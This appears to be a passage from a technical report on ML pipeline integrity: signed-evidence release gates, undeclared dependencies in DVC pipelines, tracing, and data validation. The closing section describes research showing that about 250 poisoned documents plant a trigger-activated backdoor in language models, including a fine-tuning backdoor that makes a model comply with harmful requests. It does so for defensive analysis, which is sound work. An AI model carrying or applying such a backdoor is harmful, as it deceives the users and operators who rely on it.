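| Matching context | q.context = H(χ) | The result is for this intended use, deployment setting and risk tier |
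| Matching dependencies | q.inputs = D(k), and q.digest(d) = v(d) for every d in D(k) | The record lists the inputs that the policy lists, and the candidate has the same versions of them |
| Unexpired age | t ≤ q.time + τ(k) | The result is not older than the policy allows |
| Passing status | q.status = pass | The candidate passed |

The policy supplies S(k), C(k), D(k) and τ(k). C(k) is the control's contract, which combines its list of inputs, maximum age and permitted signers. The candidate supplies χ, which describes its context, and v(d), the digest of its copy of input d.

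For the evaluate stage, D(k) contains `tuned-model`, `test-set` and `eval.py`. If the company fine-tunes the model again on September 8, the new weights have a new digest, so the old `eval-report` fails the dependency condition even though its signature is still good. A change to the company's documentation alone affects none of the six conditions, so the report remains valid.

The gate releases a candidate only if the team built it under the policy now in force and every mandatory control has a valid record. The list of mandatory controls depends on the risk tier, which gives a team a reason to claim a lower tier than it should. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore make the risk classification a control of its own, with a signed record tied to the context. If a team changes the tier in the context, the context no longer matches that record.

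This is a release gate, which accepts or rejects a finished candidate based on its test results. It was not designed to run before every stage, but the paper suggests using it on shared computing clusters before the scheduler accepts a release job, so that a candidate with outdated evidence uses no computing time.

Most of the conditions still make sense earlier in the pipeline. The signature and age conditions carry over unchanged, and the pseudocode above includes both. The pseudocode has no context condition, and its comparison of runs rejects a record from another month but not one made for a different intended use, deployment setting or risk tier. To check those as well, the company would have each stage put a digest of the context in its record, and the gate would compare it with the digest of the current context. The digest comparison changes slightly, because a release gate compares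 the inputs that a test read with the files in the candidate, while a stage gate compares the previous stage's outputs with the files that have just arrived. The contract condition carries over only if the company writes a contract for each stage and the stage puts the contract's digest in its record.

A passing status means less before training because the prepare stage does not pass or fail anything. The nearest equivalent is that the job ended normally. Checking this can still be useful, since the jobs behind the malicious TanStack packages had ended in failure. The rule that every mandatory control must have a record also has to be narrower before training. An evaluation of `tuned-model` cannot exist until the fine-tuning stage has produced the model, so an early gate can require records only for the inputs its own stage uses.

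### Testing the gate against nine manipulations

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their full gate with two weaker designs that they consider common in practice. The first releases the candidate if every control scheduled by the planner, the program that decides which controls to run again after a change, has passed. Many teams release software in much the same way, when every automated job passes. The second design checks that every mandatory control has a signed, passing record and that the candidate names the current policy.

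The test policy had nine controls, three risk tiers and one authorised signer for each control. Each scenario began with a release that had complete, valid evidence. With no manipulation, all three gates correctly released two candidates and held one that had failed a test. The next table gives the gates' decisions on nine manipulations and faults, where the correct decision is always to hold the release.

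| What went wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skipped a control that needed a new run | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence came from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edited a record after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signed its own test result | Released | Released | Held |
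| The evidence had expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed before release | Released | Held | Held |
| The team claimed a lower risk tier | Released | Released | Held |
| A mandatory control never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| A control depended on something it had not declared | Released | Released | Released |
| Held, out of nine | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The gate that relied on the planner never compared the evidence with the policy. It held the operation with expired evidence only because the planner had correctly rerun the control and the new run failed. The gate that verified signatures could detect altered and missing records, but it did not check whether the signer had authority over the control or whether the result belonged to the current context and file versions, so it accepted authentic results that did not apply to the operation.

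No gate detected the undeclared dependency. In that scenario, the definition of the groups in a fairness test had changed, but the policy did not list the definition among the test's inputs, so every digest the gate compared still matched. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then measured how often this happens in 714 public pipelines.

The score of eight out of nine is weak evidence of how often the gate would stop a real attacker. The gate's designers chose the manipulations, and most of them break a condition that the full gate was built to check. The designers also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key and that authorised signers report what they measured. The test does show that the conditions work as intended in code, and that verifying a signature leaves a good deal unchecked.

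The gate checks records quickly, taking about 42 microseconds per record, mostly to verify signatures. On a single Apple laptop, it finished within 0.40 milliseconds for nine controls and within 45 milliseconds for 1,000 in 95% of runs. These times do not include hashing the files. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran their whole prototype on the histories of the public pipelines, planning, signing and checking a candidate took up to 44.3 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Hashing folders took most of that time, and the gate took less than one millisecond. Hashing will take an even larger share of the time with `base-model`.

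### Reusing an earlier decision

A gate that approves `base-model` one month can sign a verification summary, the format described earlier for sharing a result with outsiders, and use it the next month instead of examining the developer's records again. According to SLSA, the summary records the verifier, the time, the policy and the policy's digest. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, documentation for its checking tool Macaron, lists this kind of caching as one of the format's purposes. The AMPEL demonstration does the same within a single run, where its release gate reads the summaries for the source code and the compiler image instead of repeating those checks.

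A cached approval applies to a digest, and the file on disk may have changed since it was approved. The gate can skip the old records, but it still has to hash `base-model` and compare the result with the digest in the summary. It should also compare the policy digest in the summary with the current policy's digest and set a maximum age for approvals, since an approval under last year's rules may no longer be sufficient.

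Reusing a test result takes more care. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that, under four conditions, reuse leads to the same release decision as rerunning every control.

1. Each control's declared inputs include everything that could change its result.
2. The gate compares every one of those inputs by digest, or by another definition of "the same" that the policy sets out.
3. The same inputs always lead to the same result, or both methods apply the same statistical rule.
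4. The gate checks the validity conditions and the list of mandatory controls.

If the declared inputs match and nothing else can affect the result, a new run would give the old answer. A language model that words its replies differently each time may not meet the third requirement. The company could then set a rule for `eval-report`, such as requiring the average score over a fixed number of replies to exceed a threshold, and apply it to both old and new results. A score near the threshold could still be above it in one run and below it in the next.

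### Failing closed without stopping the service

Failing closed protects the pipeline, but it also means that a fault in the gate can stop the pipeline. The fine-tuning job can usually wait until someone has repaired the gate. At the serve stage, however, if a server restarts at night and cannot fetch the policy, customers get no replies. Servers already running can carry on, since the gate controls only the start of an operation. The company can keep signed copies of the policy, the records and the public keys on each server, so that a restart does not depend on the network.

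in-toto's verification tool can work this way because it needs only local files. in-toto notes a drawback, which is that the tool ignores outside information about keys, including whether the owner of a PGP key (a common type of signing key) has revoked it. The project owner withdraws a key by publishing a new layout without it. A server that is cut off from the network will continue to accept the old key until its copy of the layout expires, so the expiry date limits how long a stolen key can be useful there. A short expiry reduces this risk, but it also means that a long network failure will eventually stop the server from starting.

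An unreachable transparency log is less serious for a gate that only reads records, because the gate can check a record offline if its inclusion proof and the signed root are stored with it. The gate cannot learn about anything added to the log since then, such as a suspicious record under the same key. A stage that has just finished needs access to the log, because the log has not yet accepted its record. The company can let the stage finish, keep `tuned-model` where later stages cannot read it, and release it once the proof arrives.

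If the verifier is a separate service, it can fail. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate stores only the policy and the keys, so a company could run copies on several machines and use whichever one responds. If none responds, the operation should not start. Otherwise an intruder who cannot forge a record could get past the gate by blocking its connection.

The script that calls the gate also has to block the operation when the gate returns an error. in-toto's tool returns 0 if verification passes, 1 if it fails and 2 if the caller gave it the wrong arguments. A script that stops only on 1 would start the operation if a typing mistake in its command made the tool return 2.

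Failing closed can also create a lot of unnecessary work. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's planner reruns every control when a file that no control declares changes. In their replay of public pipelines, the planner ran 54.7% of all stages under this rule, compared with 16.6% when only declared changes counted. People who wait for reruns that change nothing will probably look for a way around the gate, so it helps to provide a proper way to bypass it.

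The AMPEL demonstration uses a project with two known vulnerabilities, deliberately included, that would otherwise have stopped the build. The release engineers signed a statement that neither could be exploited in this program, and the gate accepted it. Such an exception leaves evidence of who made it and why. It should name the exact artifact and have an expiry date, so that it does not become a standing permission.

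If the company does not want a check to be able to stop the service, it can use what SLSA calls a monitor, which checks artifacts continuously and publishes the results. A monitor does not affect availability, but its findings are, according to SLSA, of limited use unless somebody acts on them.

### Who may change the policy

Anyone who can change the policy can make the gate accept anything. Torres-Arias and colleagues compare what an attacker gains by stealing different keys in in-toto. An attacker with the key for one step can forge that step's records, but the rules for later steps still limit which files can pass. If the attacker steals the project owner's key, they can write a new policy, which in-toto calls a layout, with new steps and signers. The in-toto project therefore recommends that several owners sign the layout. The company should supply all of their public keys when it runs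 the verification tool, because the tool requires a valid signature for every key it receives and for no others.

SLSA likewise recommends some protection against one person changing the expected values alone, such as requiring a second person's approval. The job that a policy controls should also be unable to change that policy. The AMPEL demonstration fetches its rules from a remote address so that a running build cannot alter them. However, it leaves the rules unsigned for readability and keeps some in the project's own repository, where anyone who can get a change approved can also change the gate. The company in the running example could keep its policy in a separate repository, with approvers who do not work on the model.

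The approvers can get the policy's first expected values from the producer over an authenticated channel. If the developer of `base-model` doesn't provide them this way, the company can use trust on first use, a weaker method described by SLSA. The company accepts the first version it receives and raises an alert if a later one has different provenance. If a model has no provenance, the company can do the same with its digest. Trust on first use detects a later substitution, but it doesn't protect the company if the first copy was already bad.

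Sometimes the policy has to change while a pipeline is running. Suppose the approvers shorten the maximum age of `eval-report` during the fine-tuning job. The serve stage will apply the new limit if each gate fetches the current policy, but would still apply the old one if the gates had loaded the policy at the start of the month. Under Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's rules, the new policy invalidates earlier results only for controls whose contracts have changed, so the company would have to repeat the evaluation if it had already run but could keep its other test results.

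## Inputs that a stage reads but never declared

A gate compares digests only for declared dependencies, which are the inputs that the pipeline definition lists for a stage. In the manipulation tests described earlier, a change to an undeclared input was the only fault that no gate detected.

Suppose `eval.py` begins with `import scoring`. That line loads `scoring.py`, which contains the rule for marking a reply right or wrong. The policy lists `tuned-model`, `test-set` and `eval.py` for the evaluate stage, but nobody thought to list `scoring.py`.

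1. On September 2 the evaluate stage gives `tuned-model` a score of 91%. The pass mark is 85%, so the stage signs a passing `eval-report`.
2. On September 4 a colleague notices that `scoring.py` counts empty replies as correct, and fixes it.
3. On September 5 the company prepares a release that also changes some documentation. The three declared inputs have the same digests as before, so the gate accepts the old report.
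4. A new evaluation would have given 79%, and the gate would have held the release.

The stage gate's rule against extra files does not apply to `scoring.py`, because the rule covers only files handed over by earlier stages and `scoring.py` was already in the code folder.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call a declaration sound if D\*(k) ⊆ D(k), which is the first of their conditions for reuse. D(k) is the policy's list of inputs for control k, and D\*(k) is the smallest set of inputs whose values can change the control's result, including data, settings, code and the software environment. In the example, `scoring.py` belongs to D\*(k) but not to D(k), so the declaration is unsound. Extra inputs don't make a declaration unsound. The company could declare its entire repository, but then it would have to repeat the evaluation whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the documentation. The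 gate cannot itself test for soundness, because it is given only D(k).

### Why a pipeline tool misses the change

Data Version Control (DVC) is an open-source tool for running pipelines like the company's. Its `dvc.yaml` file lists each stage's command, dependencies, settings and outputs, and its `dvc.lock` file keeps the hashes and settings from the last run. When the user enters `dvc repro`, DVC reruns only the stages whose definition or listed inputs have changed.

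O'Brien (2021) explains in *February ’21 Community Gems* that when a script imports a module that the stage does not list, DVC does not detect changes to that module. It returns the old result with a message that nothing has changed. DVC does not track what happens inside a command, which might start a Python script, a compiled program or anything else that a terminal accepts. The user can list the module or the folder that contains it. The user can also force a rerun, but someone has to remember to do it.

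When a forgotten file is added as a dependency later, `dvc commit` can record it without rerunning the stage, according to DVC's *How to Add Dependencies or Outputs*. If the file has changed since the last run, `dvc.lock` will then pair the changed file with the old output. The company should rerun the stage unless it knows that the file is the same.

### A replay of 714 public pipelines

To find out how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied the histories of 714 public projects that use DVC. They started with 3,524 candidates from code searches and kept those with at least two stages, at least one Python stage they could analyse, and at least ten usable commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files). The final collection had 38,083 commits. The median project had four stages and contributed 23 commits.

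For each commit, this part of the study determined which stages DVC would have rerun and which it would have reused, without running the pipelines. It then compared these results with a reference set, a fuller list of the inputs that each stage seems to need, compiled by static analysis (examining code without running it).

1. Find the script that the stage's command starts.
2. Follow the script's imports to other files in the project, then follow the imports in those files, and so on.
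3. Add any settings files that the code mentions by name.
4. Ignore edits to comments and to settings that the code never names.

A stale reuse is a case where DVC would have kept an old result even though the reference set required a new run.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but it reused at least one stale stage in 3.3% of commits (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.5%). This happened at least once in 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%). Changed code caused the stale reuse in 88% of the flagged commits, and changed settings caused it in the rest. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran their full release gate on most of the same histories, it released all 1,237 commits that had reused a stale stage.

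Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale results. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the stages that start a Python script left out at least one piece of local code, and 6% of these stages did not list the script itself. These omissions usually cause no trouble, because the unlisted file seldom changes unless a listed file changes too.

Evaluation stages were the most exposed. They made up 15% of all stages in the replay but 29% of the stale reuses.

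| Kind of stage | Share of reused results that were stale | Share of all stale reuses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4.9% | 29% |
| Training | 2.8% | 18% |
| Data preparation | 2.0% | 32% |
| Other | 1.7% | 21% |

The fault is a problem here because a release gate relies on evaluation results. But the classification is rough, since it depends on words such as "test" or "score" in a stage's name or command. Among stages that record metrics or plots in DVC, stale reuse occurred in only 0.9% of commits.

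Public projects may be a poor guide to company pipelines. Many DVC repositories are coursework or personal projects, and most commits are not releases. In the 22 projects with five or more GitHub stars, DVC's rule reran 46.4% of stages, compared with 16.6% overall, so a busy professional project might save much less. Their rate of stale reuse was similar, at 3.0%, but with so few projects the interval runs from 0.6% to 10.3%. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it. Its authors have published their code and the list of commits, which should make checking easier.

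### How many stale results were wrong

A changed input does not always change the output. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla read the code behind 40 randomly chosen stale reuses and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of those, or 35% of the sample, the change could plausibly have altered the result. For example, one project had rewritten the instructions given to the language models it was testing, and another had switched a text-cleaning step back on. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as adding a function that the stage did not use. The remaining four cases were false positives, flagged because a shared script contained the name of a file that the stage did not read.

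In about 1.2% of commits (3.3% × 35%), DVC would have reused a result that was probably out of date in a way that mattered. This figure is rough, since the confidence interval for the 35% alone runs from 22% to 50%.

They also tried to check whether the reused results were wrong by running the code. For each of 40 flagged events, they ran the stage twice on the earlier commit and once on the later one. If the two runs on the earlier commit agreed and the later run differed, the reused result was wrong. Only three events produced a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of them.

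The stage whose output changed was in a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave. Its command named `params.yaml`, but the stage did not declare that file as an input. The commit added 13 columns to a list in the file, and the resulting data table changed with it.

Most of the other events failed before they could help answer the question. Five needed a file the project did not supply, and five needed a software package it did not declare. Four gave different outputs in the two runs on the same commit. Three successes are too few to estimate an error rate, but the failures suggest that many public pipelines cannot run with only what they declare.

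### The Cook County property valuations

The Cook County Assessor's Office values property for taxation in and around Chicago. In 2021, it used a statistical model to produce initial estimates of the market value of most Chicago homes, according to its *Residential Modeling Characteristics (Chicago)*. The office publishes the model's pipeline, which runs on DVC.

According to Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, the pipeline declared its data, settings and outputs, but did not declare the scripts it ran until August 2024. The project nevertheless instructed users to run `dvc repro` and let DVC determine which stages were necessary.

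On January 24, 2024, a developer changed the line in the evaluation script that limits the estimated values before the script calculates how fairly the model treats different properties. The line had used `pmin`, which reduces any estimate above 1 to 1, and the developer replaced it with `pmax`, which raises any estimate below 1 to 1. House prices are far above 1, so the old version would have reduced them all to 1, while the new version leaves them unchanged. However, `dvc repro` would have kept the old fairness statistics after the change because the script was not a listed dependency. A gate that checked only the declared inputs would have accepted those outdated statistics.

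In August 2024 the maintainers added each stage's script to its dependencies. The replay showed stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before this fix, including 50 in which DVC would have reused an outdated evaluation. It showed none in the next 141 commits.

The maintainers chose this repair themselves, which is some evidence that the analysis found a real fault. The later result does not prove that the declarations are now complete, because the static analysis can miss inputs too. There is no evidence that the office published an outdated report, because the replay shows what DVC would have done by default, and the staff could have forced a full run.

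### What the remedies cost

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla applied several stricter rules to the same histories. The last column also counts changes to environment files, such as the list of software packages a project installs.

| Rule | Stages run | Commits with stale code or settings | Commits with any stale input, including the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stages whose declared inputs changed | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
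| Also count imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also count imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change that no stage declares | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Always rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding imported code to a stage's declared inputs seems worthwhile. It raises the share of stage runs that execute by 1.8 percentage points and still avoids 81.6% of runs. A program can find the imports, so nobody has to maintain the list by hand.

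The drop to 0.4% is partly a result of how the study measured success. The reference set consists of imported code and named settings, so a rule that adds all the imported code necessarily removes every stale reuse that such code causes. Code caused 88% of the flagged commits, which leaves 12% of the original 3.3%, or 0.4%. This figure doesn't include errors that static analysis cannot detect.

Environment files are harder to judge because a new version of a numerical library might change every score or none, and reading the project's code will not show which. The cautious choice is to rerun every Python stage when the environment changes, which brings the total to 26.2% of stages. The company could instead list the digest of its container image as an input, so that any change to the installed software counts as a change to the stage.

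Rerunning everything after an unexplained change takes about twice as much work as counting imports and the environment as inputs, and leaves the same 0.4%. It can still fail when one stage declares a file and another reads it without declaring it, because a change to that file counts as explained and doesn't trigger a full rerun.

### Rerunning a random sample

The company could also rerun a random share of the stages that it would otherwise reuse, and compare the new outputs with the old. This can expose a missing input even if nobody knows what the input is. If p is the share it reruns, and a faulty declaration affects n releases, the probability that every release escapes a check is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1 and n = 10:

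(1 − 0.1)^10 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

After ten affected releases, there is still a 35% chance that nobody has rerun the stage. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 releases.

The calculation also assumes that every rerun exposes the fault. If only 35% of stale inputs change the output, as in the audit, the chance of finding the fault in each release falls to 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. If the releases are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is 0.965^10, or about 70%. A stage whose output varies randomly between runs will also raise false alarms.

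In the replay, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that a team's response to discovering an undeclared file mattered more than the discovery itself. With a 10% sample, declaring each missing file when it was found reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22%, because developers kept adding new files with the same problem. Switching the whole project to automatic import tracking after the first discovery reduced it by 55%, and tracking imports from the beginning reduced it by 87%. These figures are for reruns that always expose a stale input. If reruns expose one only 35% of the time, the first two reductions fall to 12% and 41%.

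### Watching which files a program opens

To open a file, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the operating system. A tracing tool can record these calls while the stage runs. Any file that appears in the trace but not in the policy is an undeclared input.

Suppose `eval.py` also reads a file of instructions for each type of customer question and builds each file's name at runtime. The next table shows which undeclared inputs each method would detect.

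| Undeclared input | Static analysis | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| `scoring.py`, which `eval.py` imports | Finds it | Finds it |
| `prompts/refunds.txt`, whose name the code assembles as it runs | Misses it | Finds it |
| `prompts/returns.txt`, which the code opens only for questions about returns | Misses it | Finds it only if the test includes such a question |
| Exchange rates from a website | Misses them | A file trace misses them |

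Software builds have the same problem. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) gives the example of a file that the build generates, which does not yet exist when static analysis examines the project. In *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020) compared traced files with declared inputs in projects that used the build tools Make and Gradle. They found missing inputs in 249 of 300 Make projects and 58 of 312 Gradle projects. Developers later fixed 235 of the reported faults, which included other kinds besides missing inputs.

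Gradle can run several tasks inside one process, so a trace that groups files by process mixes up the tasks' inputs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues solved this by printing a marker at the start and end of each task. A machine learning pipeline that runs several stages in one Python process would need similar markers.

A build tool can also work without any declarations. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, present Rattle, which traces each command, stores hashes of the files it reads and writes, and skips the command next time if they are all unchanged. They tested it on past versions of the text editor Vim. In one version, a developer had changed a file that every part of the program used indirectly but that the Make script did not list. Rattle rebuilt all the affected parts, while Make rebuilt none of them.

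The overhead of tracing depends on the method. One of the simplest is `ptrace`, a Linux debugging facility that pauses a program at each system call so that another program can inspect it. *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024) recommends a filter that stops only at the relevant calls, because pausing at every call adds a lot of overhead. *LaForge* (2021), another build tool, uses such a filter and handles the most common calls through a faster library. eBPF avoids many of the pauses by running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues measured eBPF's overhead on a job that wrote 50,000 files in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026).

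| Method | Test | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Library added to each program (Spall and colleagues) | Building a small program | 5% of build time on Linux, 21% on Windows |
| Filtered `ptrace` and a library (*LaForge*) | Building 14 software packages | Median of 16.1% of build time |
| Unfiltered `ptrace` (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | Make and Gradle builds | Builds took about twice as long |
| eBPF at the kernel's security checks (Houssel and colleagues) | Writing 50,000 files | 7% to 13% of processor time |

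None of these tests involved training a model. A training job that spends most of its time on calculations and opens a few large files would probably slow down less. One that opens millions of small images might have a slowdown closer to that of the file test. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes tracing the system calls of running models. It also uses `ptrace` in its first version, but notes that eBPF can add much less overhead.

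A trace can be missing events without any sign of it. The library that Spall and colleagues used on Linux cannot record files opened by programs that bypass it, including most programs written in Go. Houssel and colleagues tested four research systems that turn traces into graphs, and in most tests these lost 90% to 100% of events. A fifth system, eAudit, lost none and added 12% to processor time in the file test, but it produced only a raw list of events. A malicious program can also make some tracers record the wrong file name by changing the name in memory after the tracer reads it and before the kernel uses it. The company should therefore choose a tracer that reports lost events and reject any trace with gaps.

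A trace describes a run that has already happened, so the gate cannot use it to check in advance what a new stage will read. The company can use the first run to write the declaration and check later runs against it. If a later run opens an undeclared file, the pipeline should hold back its output until someone adds the file to the policy or changes the code. The company can also run the stage in a container that holds only the declared files, so any attempt to open another file fails immediately. ReproZip, described in *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026), can help fill such a container. It traces a program, then packs the code with the files, libraries and settings the program used, so that someone else can run it on another machine.

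## Checking new data that has no known-good hash

The tickets that customers wrote in August reach the prepare stage without an expected hash. The prepare stage's signed record supplies one for `tickets-clean`, but no earlier stage could sign for `tickets-raw`. A developer who trains a model on freshly crawled web pages has the same problem with far more documents.

The company should still hash the new tickets so that it can detect later changes. But if the export program lost half the tickets before the company hashed the file, the incomplete file will match its hash in every later comparison. The company therefore also needs to check the content against its expectations.

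### From file format to distribution

A content check can test the new batch in several layers. Each row of `tickets-raw` is one ticket.

| Layer | Rule for `tickets-raw` | A fault that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Every line is a complete JSON entry | The export stopped in the middle of a ticket |
| Schema (the list of columns and their types) | Every ticket has the columns `opened`, `closed`, `category`, `message` and `reply` | A software update renamed `category` to `topic` |
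| Ranges and missing values | `category` has one of four values, and at most 1% of replies are empty | The export left out the replies from one office |
| Relations between columns | `closed` is never earlier than `opened` | The export swapped day and month in one column |
| Distribution | Each category has about the same share of tickets as last month | Most tickets in one category went missing |

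The order matters because a program cannot count categories in a file it cannot read. Checks further down the table also give less certain results. A missing column is almost always a fault, while a change in the categories may only mean customers had different problems that month.

Checks on single columns can miss serious damage. Suppose a sorting error moves every reply down by one row. Each column still contains the same values, so its range and distribution are unchanged, but every message is now paired with another customer's reply. A rule that compares the two columns could catch this, for example by requiring any order number in the reply to appear in the message too.

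### TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ

Google developed TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) for its own pipelines. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that input errors can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, and that companies should treat data as a production asset. Google was using the approach to check petabytes of data every day, according to Colyer in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*.

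TensorFlow's current guide describes the procedure.

1. TFDV computes statistics for each column of an existing dataset, such as how often each value occurs.
2. It infers a first schema from these statistics.
3. A person reviews the schema and corrects it.
4. TFDV computes the same statistics for a new batch and lists every disagreement with the schema as an anomaly.

In the guide's example, a column of payment types contains the unknown value "Prcard" in fewer than 1% of cases. Someone then has to decide whether to correct the data or add the value to the schema. The review in step 3 is important because TFDV infers the schema from whatever data it receives. If a tenth of July's replies were missing, a schema inferred from July's data could allow the same fault in August.

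*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) presented Deequ, which Amazon publishes as open-source software. Users write "unit tests" for data, like the small automatic tests that programmers write for code. Deequ turns these tests into counts, sums and similar queries, and runs them on Apache Spark, which spreads the work over many computers.

Since counts can be added together, Deequ can update its results for a growing dataset by reading only the new part. Suppose 89,100 of 90,000 old tickets have a reply, and so do 9,000 of 10,000 new ones. The total is 98,100 out of 100,000, or 98.1%. The full dataset would pass a rule that requires replies in 95% of tickets, even though a tenth of the new ones have none. The company should therefore also test the new batch separately.

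Deequ can also derive a limit from earlier batches. Slides from Berlin Buzzwords (2019) include a test that raises an alarm if a batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the usual size. If the company normally gets 10,000 tickets a month with a standard deviation of 400, the test accepts batches of 8,800 to 11,200. Deequ can suggest other rules from a profile of existing data, but *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* left tests designed for particular kinds of model to future work, so people who know the model still have to decide which columns matter.

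### A true alarm and a false one

To compare the categories in two batches, TFDV can use the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any category's share:

d(p, q) = max |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) and q(i) are the shares of category i in the old and new batches. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.05, or five percentage points. The table compares the July batch with two possible August batches. In one, the export program loses 1,800 of the 2,000 tickets about returns. In the other, a strike at a delivery firm causes 3,000 extra complaints.

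| Category | July | August with lost tickets | August with a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4,000 (40.0%) | 4,000 (48.8%) | 7,000 (53.8%) |
| Billing | 2,500 (25.0%) | 2,500 (30.5%) | 2,500 (19.2%) |
| Returns | 2,000 (20.0%) | 200 (2.4%) | 2,000 (15.4%) |
| Technical | 1,500 (15.0%) | 1,500 (18.3%) | 1,500 (11.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,200 | 13,000 |
| Largest difference | | 0.176 (returns) | 0.138 (delivery) |
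| Decision | | Alarm | Alarm |

The first alarm is true, because a model trained on this batch would learn very little about returns. The second is false in that the export worked correctly and the tickets are real. The company might still decide not to train on so many complaints about one strike, but that is a modeling choice. Deequ's size test would also have raised an alarm in both cases.

A threshold of 0.15 would separate these two batches, but it would miss an export that lost only half of the returns tickets, because returns would then make up 11.1% of the batch, a difference of 0.089. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more faults through. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce false alarms with a better method in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. In a case study at a large technology company, they reported that its precision,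 the share of alarms that point to real faults, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alarm in five had been real with the earlier method, about two in five would be real with the new one.

Small batches produce false alarms by chance. If 40% of all tickets concern delivery and each batch has only 200 tickets, the difference in that share between two batches has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.049. This category alone would cross the 0.05 threshold in about 31% of comparisons, even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 tickets per batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.007, and such alarms would be extremely rare.

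The L-infinity distance also ignores all differences except the largest. If five categories each gain four percentage points and five others each lose four, a fifth of the tickets have in effect changed category, but the distance is only 0.04. The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses every category. It measures how far each batch is from the average of the two, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. According to TensorFlow's guide, it also works for numbers such as message length, which the L-infinity check does not cover.

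Either measure can miss slow changes if the company compares each batch only with the one before. A category that grows by four points a month never crosses the threshold, but after five months it has grown by 20. A second comparison with a fixed, approved batch would catch this.

### Training data and serving data

Training data is the past examples a model learns from, and serving data is the requests it receives in use. TensorFlow (2018) uses the term "training/serving skew" for a difference between the two in values or distribution. According to TensorFlow's overview of TFDV, skew commonly arises when a team lacks enough suitable data and trains on a different collection, or when a faulty sampling method picks an unrepresentative part of the real requests.

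Some differences between training and serving data are intentional. Training data must include the `reply` column because the model learns to write replies, but a new request has no reply yet. TFDV handles this with one schema and two "environments", so the company can require `reply` in training and leave it out in serving.

A check on a single request can cover the format, the columns, the permitted values and the relations between columns. It has to be quick because a customer is waiting. If the request fails, the company can pass it to an employee and keep the service running. TFDV can also test examples one at a time, but the version in the guide tests those in a stored file and then reports statistics on the faulty ones.

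One request has no distribution, so the company has to collect many requests before it can compare their distribution with the training data's. Suppose an error on the website labels every request "billing". Each request is valid on its own. After 500 requests, billing's share is 100%, compared with 25% in training, and the distance of 0.75 makes the error obvious. By then the model has answered 500 customers with the wrong label in its input. A batch comparison would miss one badly damaged request among 10,000, because that request changes any share by at most 0.0001. A check on the individual request could stop it.

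### What 250 documents can do

A content check is much better at catching accidents than sabotage. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents this takes by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack worked if a model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times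 more clean text than the smallest.

The poisoned documents had about 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poison's share was therefore:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

The 0.05 threshold in the ticket example is about 31,000 times larger, so a distribution check would not detect the poisoned documents even if they had a category to themselves. A check on individual documents would be more likely to catch this particular attack, since gibberish is conspicuous.

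Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Their attacker wrote both the requests and the answers. A customer who can write only the `message` column has less control over what the model learns, but someone with access to the support system could change both columns.

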